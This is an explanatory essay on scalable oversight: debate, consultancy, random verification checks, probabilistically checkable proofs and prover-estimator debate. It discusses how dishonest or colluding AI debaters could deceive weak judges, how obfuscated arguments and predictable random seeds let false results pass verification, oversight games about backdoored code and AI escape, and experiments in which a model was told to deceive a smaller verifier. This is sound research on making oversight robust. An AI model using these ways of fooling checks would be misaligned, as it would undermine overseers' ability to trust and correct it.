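Debaters may be able to settle a question themselves when a weak judge can't decide who has won. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models with different answers look for the "crux", the premise or step they disagree on. After each exchange, each model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives the verdict.

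The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions where exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. The weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, averaged 62.1% after these discussions and 49.2% after debates with fixed positions. Picking between the two answers at random would have scored 50%, so the debates gave these judges no useful guidance about which model to believe.

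The discussions look less impressive compared with always accepting the first answer of the better model in each pair, which would have scored 64.6%. This rule requires knowing which model is better, but earlier tests could show that. Discussion beat the rule by about 3 points for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but fell about 8 points short of it for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

Discussion helped weak judges most. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, the weakest group of judges did 6.3 points better with discussion than with debate, while the two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from opposing arguments that weak judges can't follow.

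But the weak judge had almost no effect on the outcome. The models agreed at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The judge therefore offered no protection if the models agreed on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap. They assume that the models are generally honest. If so, the method is a reasonable way to combine two opinions, but two dishonest models could get a wrong answer accepted by agreeing on it.

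### Wider gaps between overseer and overseen

A critic may help a judge that is slightly weaker than the producer and still be of little use when the difference is large. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how success changes with the gap. They had models play four games in which one side tries to get past the other's oversight, and rated each model with the Elo system used in chess. If *E*ₒ is the overseer's rating in a game and *E*ₚ its opponent's, the overseer's chance of winning is

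1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₚ − *E*ₒ)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points lower should therefore win about 9% of the time. The researchers compared these game-specific ratings with ratings of general ability from a website where people vote on models' answers. In debate, judges with higher general ratings usually did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning over the judge. That is a good sign for debate, although on one of the four sets of questions ability made little difference to either side.

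They used the trends to estimate what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a somewhat stronger one, which then oversaw a stronger one still, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so if three steps each work 80% of the time, all three succeed 51% of the time. Each added step makes the gaps between models smaller but adds another chance of failure. The estimates below use the best number of steps for a total gap of 400 points in general ability.

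| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate has a much higher estimated success rate than the other games, but only because guessing wins half of all debates and almost none of the other games. At 51.7%, the judge does barely better than guessing. As the gap grows, the estimate for debate levels off near 50%, while success in the other games generally keeps falling.

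These numbers are extrapolations, because the most and least capable models in the study were only 274 points apart and the estimates extend to a gap of 400. The debate results rest on 20 questions from each of four datasets, and all of the models are well behind current ones. The figures are stronger evidence that success depends on the gap than that debate stops working at a particular point.

### Average accuracy and soundness

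Most of these experiments report how often the judge was right, but a judge can score well on that measure by deferring to a good model. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes an extreme case, a hypothetical procedure called OpenTrust in which the judge always believes the answer a model chooses.

One proposed score measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. Suppose a judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 when a model argues for it, and the wrong answer a probability of 0.6 when the model argues for that. The score is the difference between the natural logarithms, log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero because a lie is as convincing as the truth. In a small test on school mathematics problems, debate scored higher than letting the judge decide alone,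 and consultancy scored lower.

A positive score means that training on the judge's verdicts would reward honesty more than lying. This is valuable, but it doesn't establish soundness. The judge in the example still gives a lie a probability of 0.6, and a higher reward for honesty would not deter a producer trying to get a particular wrong answer accepted.

The strongest evidence that debate resists such pressure is Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. However, both sides became more persuasive together, and the judges could rely on verified quotations. The models had also been trained to be honest, which Kenton and colleagues say may have made them worse at defending wrong answers. Researchers did not train a producer to get wrong answers past the critic and judge in any of these debate experiments. Engels and colleagues also mention that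 two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, which is easier to imagine when both are copies of one model. Theorems guarantee soundness for some forms of debate, but only under assumptions that these experiments don't test.

If neither the critic nor the judge can detect a certain kind of error, the judge will accept every wrong answer from a producer that makes only that kind of error, no matter how many rounds the debate runs.

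## Random spot checks of a matrix product and a timetable

For some tasks, a verifier can limit how often it accepts wrong outputs, whatever errors the producer makes, without using a critic or trusting anyone. The best-known example is a check of matrix multiplication that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. It works even against a producer with unlimited computing power, and it takes far less computation than multiplying the matrices.

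### Freivalds' check

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To find one entry of the product of two matrices A and B, you multiply the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and add up the results. If both matrices have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this schoolbook method takes 1,000 multiplications for each of a million entries, or a billion in total.

Suppose a producer returns a matrix C and claims that AB = C. The verifier does the following:

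1. Toss a coin for each of the 1,000 columns of C, and write the results as a list *r* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by *r*, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(B*r*).
3. Multiply C by *r*, and accept only if the answer equals A(B*r*).

This works because (AB)*r* always equals A(B*r*), so the verifier can compute the true product times *r* without calculating the product itself.

For example, suppose the true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and the producer writes 51 instead of 50. If *r* is (1, 0), both sides equal the first column, 19 and 43, and the wrong matrix passes. If *r* is (0, 1), the check compares the second columns, and 51 doesn't match 50. If *r* is (1, 1), the check adds the columns, and 94 doesn't match 93. If *r* is (0, 0), both sides are zero, and the wrong matrix passes again. So two of the four possible lists expose the error.

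A wrong matrix of any size passes with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry *d*, say in row *i* and column *j*. C can pass only if row *i* of D, multiplied by *r*, gives zero. Suppose the verifier tosses the coin for column *j* last. The other columns have already contributed some total *S*, so the last coin makes the result either *S* or *S* + *d*. Because *d* isn't zero, at most one of these is zero, and the result is nonzero with probability at least 1/2. The argument doesn't depend on how many errors there are, where they are or how the producer chose them.

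Each round multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes about three million multiplications of numbers. Twenty rounds with fresh coin tosses take about 60 million, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method. A wrong C passes all twenty rounds with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. A correct C always passes if the arithmetic is exact.

The check needs fewer rounds with larger random numbers than with coin tosses. *Maverick* (2026) uses the check to verify AI computations that a user has delegated to someone else's computer. It draws the entries of *r* from a finite field, a number system with a limited set of values. A wrong product then passes a round with probability at most one divided by the number of values, so one round with a million values is about as reliable as twenty rounds of coin tosses. But if B is a single column, checking the product takes about as much work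 as calculating it.

### Why the random numbers must come last

The proof assumes that the coin tosses are independent of the errors. The producer must therefore commit to C before the verifier draws *r*, and must be unable to predict *r*. A producer who knows that *r* will be (1, 1) can replace the row (43, 50) with (1043, −950). Both rows add up to 93, so the wrong one passes.

Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, tested what happens when this condition fails. Their records included the seed from which a computer generates *r*, so that readers could recheck published hardware measurements. Anyone with the seed can repeat the check, including a dishonest producer who has not yet submitted the result. Alpay and Başaran used the seed to change a product by 50% of its overall size, and the changed product passed. Comparing results across devices did not reveal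 the error either, because when they made the same change on four devices, all four wrong results passed and agreed with each other.

They solved this by calculating *r* from C's hash, a short code that changes unpredictably whenever C changes. The check then rejected the wrong product on all four devices, and readers could still repeat the check later without contacting anyone.

This solution weakens the original guarantee. A producer can also calculate the hash and try wrong matrices until one passes. With twenty rounds of coin tosses, this takes about a million attempts on average, so a hash-based check needs a much smaller error probability. Even then, a producer with unlimited computing power could keep searching until a wrong matrix passed.

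The hash must also cover everything the producer could still change. *VRMaaS* (2026) warns that if the hash leaves out part of the statement or an earlier message, a dishonest producer can see the challenge first and choose the missing part to fit. Even a complete hash may not be enough for more elaborate checks, such as GKR, a method for verifying long computations. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) cites Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, who construct, for every choice of hash function, a computation for which the hash-based version of GKR accepts a false statement. A verifier that can wait for the answer and then choose its challenge at random avoids these problems.

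The verifier also has to check the right matrices. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) points out that a system could otherwise verify one product and then use another. Confirming that the matrices are the right ones is difficult if A or B is secret, as the internal weights of a commercial AI model often are. A company can publish a code that commits it to those weights, but *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that an auditor can't multiply by numbers that the code conceals. The auditor needs either the weights or further proof about them.

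Rounding leaves a smaller gap, because computers round most of their results and even a correct product doesn't match exactly. Alpay and Başaran therefore accept any mismatch up to three times the largest one they measured on correct products. On one device, a producer who didn't know *r* could alter about 0.1% of the output undetected with 16-bit numbers, or 0.5% with 8-bit ones.

### One conflict among 100 requirements

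Spot checks are much less effective on a timetable. Zhang and colleagues imagine an LLM that schedules a conference with ten sessions and claims there are no conflicts. The organiser breaks this claim into 100 requirements. Ten cover whether each session suits the availability of its speakers and room. The other 90 cover the 45 pairs of sessions, with one requirement per pair about shared speakers and one about shared rooms.

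Suppose only one of a timetable's 100 requirements fails, because Lee gives a talk from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15. An organiser who checks one requirement at random has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the conflict. To have a 95% chance, the organiser needs 299 random checks if the same requirement can come up more than once (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05), or 95 if each check covers a different requirement. Sampling without repeats therefore saves only five checks compared with checking all 100, which would be certain to find the conflict.

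Matrices are easier to check only with some methods. If the verifier recalculated randomly chosen entries of C instead, it would need to check 950,000 of them, using 950 million multiplications, to have a 95% chance of finding a single wrong entry among a million. Freivalds' check does better because each number in C*r* is the sum of a random selection of entries from a row of C, so a single wrong entry affects half of all possible tests.

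The organiser could mix requirements in the same way, by picking about half of them at random and counting how many fail. A single conflict would change the count half the time. But the timetable has no shortcut for finding the count, so the organiser would have to check about 50 requirements one by one. For the matrix product, the verifier can use the rule (AB)*r* = A(B*r*) to get the correct mixture of entries without calculating any of them.

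Sampling works well if errors are common. With ten conflicts among the 100 requirements, 29 random draws would find at least one with 95% probability, but an adversary can choose to create only one conflict.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, found the same weakness in checks of downloaded AI models. Many people run compressed copies of a model, often made by a third party who could alter it. A user could check a copy by compressing a random sample of the original's blocks and comparing the results with the same blocks in the copy. If *m* of the file's *N* blocks are wrong, a sample of *k* blocks includes at least one of them with a probability between 1 − e^(−*km*/*N*) and *km*/*N*. The number of checks needed therefore grows in proportion to *N*/*m*. In a file with a million blocks, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of detection if 1,000 blocks are wrong, but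 950,000 are needed if only one is wrong.

Liu and Tsai slightly changed a model's stored numbers for a single word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Because such small alterations can change a model's output, they recommend repeating the whole compression and comparing every block.

That deeper check requires information that users rarely have. None of 198 popular model files came with a full record of the software settings that produced it. Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings for eight files from four publicly available models and reproduced seven of the files exactly.

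### When the verifier makes mistakes

Freivalds' proof assumes that the verifier does the arithmetic correctly, while Zhang and colleagues' protocol is meant for a person who might make mistakes. The claim and the records stay fixed during the review. The person keeps an evidence score that starts at 1, and in each round they ask the LLM for a detail and check it. If the check fails, they reject the claim and the review ends. If it passes, the score rises, and they accept the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest false-acceptance probability they will tolerate. If δ is 5%, the score has to reach 20.

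The increase depends on two numbers. The first, *q*, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, which is 1/2 for one round of Freivalds' check and 0.99 for one random requirement from the timetable. The other, *c*, is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly. If every mistake lets a false claim through, the claim passes with a probability of

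*p* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*),

and each pass multiplies the score by 1/*p*.

The protocol accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the LLM adapts its answers. When a claim is false, each check multiplies the score by 1/*p* with probability at most *p*, and otherwise ends the review with a score of zero. The average score therefore never exceeds 1, so the score can reach 20 in at most 5% of reviews.

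The other guarantee concerns true claims. If an honest LLM gives an adequate answer with probability at least *a* in each round, and *n* passes are enough to reach the threshold, the person accepts a true claim within *n* rounds with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ. If *ac* is 0.98, this lower bound is about 90% for five rounds but only 67% for twenty.

Zhang and colleagues let the organiser both draw requirements at random and follow up on suspicious entries. Only the random draws' chance of finding a conflict counts as evidence, because the LLM's answers could steer the follow-up questions away from the conflict.

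The timetable then needs an impractical number of checks. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly and wants δ to be 5%, the timetable must pass 332 checks to be accepted when every question is drawn at random, and 1,663 when only one in five is. The researchers had allowed for 20. At that error rate, a correct timetable's guaranteed chance of passing 332 checks is less than one in a quadrillion.

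### Several small checks or one large one

The method does much better on a matrix product. A person can check the product of two 20-by-20 matrices by multiplying them directly or by running five rounds of Freivalds' check. Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches with the same tools and total effort. The targets are to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time.

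| Review | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five rounds of Freivalds' check | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |
| One direct multiplication, with half the assumed mental load | 3.4% | 96.6% | Yes |

Direct multiplication exposes every error when the person does it correctly, but the model allows a 6.2% chance of a mistake, and no other check would catch an error missed because of it. A round of Freivalds' check can miss an error even when the person does everything right, but a wrong product is accepted only if it passes all five rounds. Five is the only number of rounds that works here, because four could accept 6.5% of false claims and six would lower the guarantee for true claims below 90%.

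Several small checks are better than one large check only if each is so much easier that it makes up for the checker spending less effort on it and for having more checks that could fail. A checker with more expertise can make the large check reliable enough to remove this advantage.

The last row of the table shows how much depends on the assumptions. Only the figure of 1/2 for each round of Freivalds' check comes from mathematics. Zhang and colleagues chose the mental loads, the effect of effort and the reliability of the LLM's answers as illustrations, and did not test the protocol on people. A measured average would not be enough either, because the guarantee needs a minimum reliability that holds after any exchange with the LLM, including one in which the LLM gives accurate details in a form that makes them hard to check. The programmers who missed most of the hidden defects in their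 code still felt confident about it, which suggests that people shouldn't estimate their own reliability.

### AI models in the verifier's role

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one AI model, the producer, defended an answer and another challenged it. The verifier model could ask about the weakest part of the argument, accept the answer or reject it. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder still. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the producer's first answer unchanged.

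| Producer | Verifier | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
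| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones. On the harder questions, it accepted wrong answers slightly more often, so its approval was no longer useful. Zhang and colleagues suggest it may have challenged only the claims it partly understood.

They then told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Haiku accepted 12 of these answers (6%). It accepted 18 (9%) when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and asked Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence, but the increase could easily be chance. Haiku had accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes, probably because those were on questions that both models found difficult, while Sonnet's deliberate lies included answers to easy questions too.

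These simulations don't test the two guarantees. The verifier models could ask any question, so there was no known minimum chance that a question would expose a false answer. The models did not keep an evidence score either. The results also cover only two ways of lying, while the guarantee against false claims covers every possible way.

### Proofs rewritten for spot checks

An ordinary proof is more like the timetable than the matrix product, since a spot check can miss a single wrong step among thousands of correct ones. But computer scientists have found a way to rewrite proofs so that reading a few random places is enough to check them.

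Sudan (2009) begins *Probabilistically checkable proofs* by turning a formal proof into a string of bits (zeros and ones) that must satisfy a long list of requirements, each involving only three bits. If the claim is false, no string satisfies them all, but some strings may satisfy all but one. Checking one of *n* requirements at random might therefore catch the error with probability of only about 1/*n*.

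The PCP theorem, proved in the early 1990s, shows that a producer can rewrite any formal proof so that the verifier reads only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is, and still rejects a false claim with at least some fixed probability. Johan Håstad later reduced the number to three bits, with a nearly one-half chance of catching a false claim. Repeating such a test quickly makes the chance of error negligible, and Arora's *How NP Got a New Definition* puts the chance of accepting an incorrect proof at 2⁻¹⁰⁰ after 300 bits.

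The rewritten proof uses an error-correcting code, which stores data so that even a small change alters a large part of what is stored. Copying the wrong line all over the proof would not achieve this, as Arora points out, because a dishonest producer could leave out the copies. One error-correcting code replaces a string of bits with a table that records, for every possible subset of the bits, whether it contains an odd or an even number of ones. Changing one bit of the original string changes the entry for every subset that includes it, which is exactly half the table. For the same reason, a wrong entry in a matrix affects half of the possible coin tosses in Freivalds' check.

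A dishonest producer could fill in a table that doesn't match any string, so the verifier needs to test for that. It picks two random subsets of bits and looks up their entries and the entry for the bits that belong to exactly one of the two. If the first two entries are both odd or both even, the third must be even, and otherwise it must be odd. A table that rarely fails this test must be close to a genuine one. Arora gives a bound of twice the test's failure rate on the share of entries that would need correcting.

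The verifier can then test many requirements at once. In a simple case, each requirement is that a particular subset of the string's bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. The verifier adds up a random selection of these requirements to get one requirement about one subset, which it can look up in the table. If the string violates even one of the original requirements, the combined one fails half the time. The timetable has no such shortcut. Real proofs involve more complicated requirements, so they need larger tables and more elaborate tests.

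As in Freivalds' check, the producer must fix the whole table before learning which entries the verifier will read. For a 100-bit string, this simple code needs a table of more than 10³⁰ entries, so researchers use more compact codes for most of the construction. *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* also describes a method by Irit Dinur that repeatedly rewrites the list of requirements. Each rewriting makes the list longer by a constant factor and doubles the share of requirements that a false claim must violate, until that share reaches a fixed level. If a false claim violates only one requirement in a million at first, about twenty rewritings are enough to reach that level.

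In 2009, Sudan still considered the length of the rewritten proofs a barrier to practical use. By then, the best constructions had brought that length much closer to the length of the original, but they required the verifier to read more bits.

None of these methods works on an argument in ordinary prose. Arora notes that the proof has to be in a formal system, such as the axioms of set theory. Every requirement must be an exact rule about bits, and "this follows from a known theorem" has no such rule until someone states the theorem formally and writes out the step. The producer therefore needs a complete formal proof before rewriting it. A verifier with an ordinary proof checker and enough computing time could check every line of that proof instead.

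## Long arguments with one hidden flaw

A random spot check of an ordinary argument will probably miss a single wrong step. In debate, the step to check is instead chosen by an opponent who wins if the argument fails. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proved that this could in theory let a weak judge decide questions far beyond its own ability, but the proof assumes that the opponent can always find the flaw.

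### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below one million. The correct count is 78,498, but the judge can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime. Alice must state how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the two counts have to add up to her total. If she gives 41,538 for the lower half and 36,961 for the upper half, her opponent Bob, who knows the real counts, disputes the upper half. Alice then has to split that count in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests it.

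The judge has followed only one path through the argument and tested one number out of a million, but if Alice and Bob both play perfectly, the result is as reliable as a full recount. If a total is wrong, at least one of its two parts is wrong, so Bob can challenge a wrong part every round until Alice is left defending a single wrong number. If the total is right and Alice tells the truth, both parts are right in every round, so Bob can't find a wrong one to challenge.

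The same method works for any computation if the judge can read a full record of the computer's memory. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through and at the end, Bob disputes one half, and they repeat this on the disputed half until they disagree about a single step. A computation with 1,000 bits of memory can run for about 10³⁰¹ steps before it starts repeating, but about 1,000 halvings reduce those to one.

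PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in unlimited time with a polynomial amount of memory, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One example is working out who wins a board game with a limited number of turns if both sides play perfectly. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to polynomial time can decide every problem in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. With only one debater and no opponent, a judge who checks the submitted answer can decide only problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

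The judge also has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes down the result of every small logical operation in a computation and Bob points to one he disputes. If there are a million operations, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which one Bob means and three more to see its inputs and output. Doubling the length of the computation adds one bit to what the judge reads.

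Irving and colleagues were less sure that people could act as judges. They imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. Alice and Bob continue until they disagree about an inference so simple that the judge can check its logic without knowing what the terms mean. Alice can't keep moving her objection because she has committed to the location of the first mistake, but this method works only if she knows that location.

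### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody can find. They called these obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard example, which comes from factoring, to show how the original kind of debate fails. Take a number *x* that is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can quickly learn from the Miller–Rabin test that *x* is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice, one of the debaters, nevertheless claims that *x* is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, so she divides the numbers in that interval into ten ranges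 and claims that none of them contains a factor.

Nine of those ten claims are true. To find the false one, Bob would need to know roughly where the smaller prime lies, and he would need about one more of its digits in each further round. By the end he would have factored *x*, which no known method can do in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. If he guesses instead, his chance of picking the right range in all 300 or so rounds is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰. So he almost certainly ends up disputing a true claim, that a particular number doesn't divide *x*, and the judge rules for Alice.

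The 2018 theorem still holds, because a debater with unlimited computing power could factor *x*. But as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out, finding the flawed sub-claim may take far more computation than producing the sub-claims did.

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe in formal logic, which works for any false claim F. In a slightly simplified version, Alice picks a statement A that nobody can settle, such as that some unimaginably distant digit of pi is even. She then makes two claims:

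1. A implies F.
2. If A implies F, then F is true.

Suppose Alice defends a false statement F by picking an unsettled statement A and claiming both "A implies F" and "not A implies F", which would together prove F. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, exactly one of her claims is false, the first if A is true and the second if A is false. Finding out which requires settling A. Alice can defend each claim in the same way with a new unsettled statement, which gives four claims, one of them false. After 20 rounds there are about a million claims, and still only one is false.

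Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions about things like melting icebergs and a ball on a string. These debates were more natural than an argument about digits of pi, which would make any judge suspicious. A dishonest debater would choose relevant sub-claims that were probably true if the answer was right and about 50% likely to be true if it was wrong. The researchers believed they could construct a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. But they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so some of these arguments may have been easier to refute than they seemed.

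### When the argument is sound

Bob can still honestly tell the judge that Alice's argument must have a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can make the same objection to a sound argument.

A judge who checks 1,000 random steps of a million-step argument has a 99.9% chance of missing a single false step, so the check will rarely distinguish a flawed argument from a sound one. The opponent's objection doesn't help either if, in both cases, the opponent insists that there is a flaw but can't locate it. A judge who believes the objection will reject every long argument, however good, and a judge who ignores it will accept nearly every obfuscated one.

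The judge could escape this problem if the honest debater could show that a competent opponent would have found any flaw that existed. Barnes and Christiano think this is possible in the factoring example. The judge can learn that factoring is hard, whereas it is much easier to search for mistakes in the proof that a primality test works. Failure to find a flaw is then evidence for the proof but not for the other argument. In physics, however, an expert may trust an argument because it resembles hundreds of problems they have solved, and may have no way to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check.

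Honest arguments also became long and fragile when the debaters spelled them out. In two examples, the debaters had written about 30 claims after expanding less than half the argument. Their largest disagreement over any final claim was roughly 100% versus 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only where random checking would also have worked. The argument must be short enough to search, or so robust that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong.

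### Judging one step at a time

People who see only one step of an argument may miss its flaw, even when an expert knows what the flaw is. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with claims about film reviews. An expert read a whole review, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with sub-claims and quotations. A second expert chose quotations to rebut each step. Other participants each saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The argument passed only if every step passed.

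| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| One step of an argument with sub-claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

The procedure looks safe but rather strict in the bottom row partly because the researchers chose the rule for combining the estimates after seeing the results. They chose it separately for each row to keep false acceptances low. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so other rules gave very different verdicts. Under one reasonable alternative, the procedure accepted 9 of the 25 false claims in the bottom row and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones.

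In eight of those nine false acceptances, the judges overlooked missing evidence. One argument was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims covered the film's politics, its reception and the reviewer's pleasure that it was spreading. None showed that the reviewer was pleased about the political message, and in fact the reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could rebut only with quotations, which cannot show that something is absent.

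These arguments averaged about four steps. Requiring every step to pass would reject even more true claims in longer arguments, because each extra step could fail its check.

### Writing out the whole argument

One way to stop Alice from hiding a flaw is to make her write out every step in a form that a person could check, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) do in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Bob reads all the steps and points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can no longer defend a claim by promising an argument that nobody has seen. Bob can find the flaw by going through the steps one by one, without having to solve any hard problem.

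The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than carrying out the argument takes, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. People would judge the same number of sentences in an AI-drafted contract whether it was ten pages long or a thousand.

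People don't always agree, so a second version of the protocol has Alice predict their judgements. Suppose she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of its methods. She must state what share of people would agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If Bob disputes this, the judge polls human raters, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to her figure.

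The fixed number of judgements can still be large, because tiny errors in Alice's predictions can add up over a long argument, so the poll has to be very precise. Even if an error in the predictions changes the final result by no more than its own size, settling one dispute would take about 20 million judgements with the constants in the published protocol. A tighter analysis could probably reduce that a great deal, but the theorem doesn't show that a handful of raters would be enough. It also assumes that people's judgements are right on the whole, and the researchers leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

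The debaters bear the larger burden. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's own reasoning may be short while the version a person could check is too long for the system to produce. In software, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of her program works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. The original debates avoided this by expanding only the part in dispute, but that also made obfuscation possible.

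### Probabilities instead of answers

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, tries to keep debates short without requiring Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each claim is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set it up as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability of each possible answer.
2. Alice breaks her argument into a few sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and in combination.
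3. Alice picks one sub-claim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that sub-claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Until the last round, Bob's next estimate settles each bet. Suppose he gives a sub-claim a 60% chance and Alice bets that this is too low. She splits it into two parts that must both be true, and Bob gives an 81% chance that they are. His estimates are inconsistent, so she wins 21 points and he loses 21. If he had said 50%, she would have lost 10. In the last round, human judgement settles the bet instead. Alice can also win an opening reward, which she is more likely to get if her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

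In the factoring example, Bob can now give the claim that *x* is prime a probability of zero, and each of the ten claims that a range contains no factor a probability of 90%. These estimates are consistent, because he is certain that exactly one of the ten is false. Suppose that Alice picks a range at random, bets that 90% is too low, and learns the truth straight away. Nine times out of ten she wins 10 points, and one time in ten she loses 90, so on average she breaks even. She could profit only by knowing where the factor is.

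The proof extends this idea to other arguments through *computational indistinguishability*. Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice can't tell them from the truth, even if better ones exist. Consider two lists of answers to many sub-claims, one containing the real answers and the other drawn at random according to Bob's probabilities. If no test within Alice's abilities can tell the lists apart on average, she can't find bets that reliably win.

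To show that such a Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with one who considers every combination of answers equally likely. If Alice has a test that can tell his estimates from the true answers, they adjust the estimates to remove the difference, then look for another test. Each adjustment makes measurable progress, so the process ends after a limited number of steps. It requires the true answers, so nobody could carry it out in practice. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists who doesn't need much more computing power than Alice. Training would have to find him by other means. The bound on Bob's size also rises steeply with the number of sub-claims per round, growing by a factor of about 80 million when that number goes from two to ten.

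Letting Bob be vague creates a problem for honest arguments. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 100 sub-claims, all of which she knows are true. Bob can insist that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives her conclusion a probability of zero but each sub-claim a probability of 99%, which is only one percentage point too low. Alice can win just one point by betting against any one of these estimates.

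The researchers therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. The argument with 100 essential sub-claims has a ρ of 100. By contrast, suppose that two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Overturning it means reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is only 4. (Mathematicians know this measure as fractional block sensitivity.)

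If the argument is stable, Bob can't reject a true conclusion without making a sizeable error about some sub-claim. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so Alice's reward for catching him outweighs her earlier losses. She must still be able to answer every sub-claim correctly herself.

If an argument isn't stable, the protocol errs towards rejecting it. Many mathematical proofs are unstable because one wrong step can ruin them. The researchers suggest having debaters prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and using the protocol for less exact ones. Their own paper shows how fragile proofs can be. An early version had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability, and three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed it.

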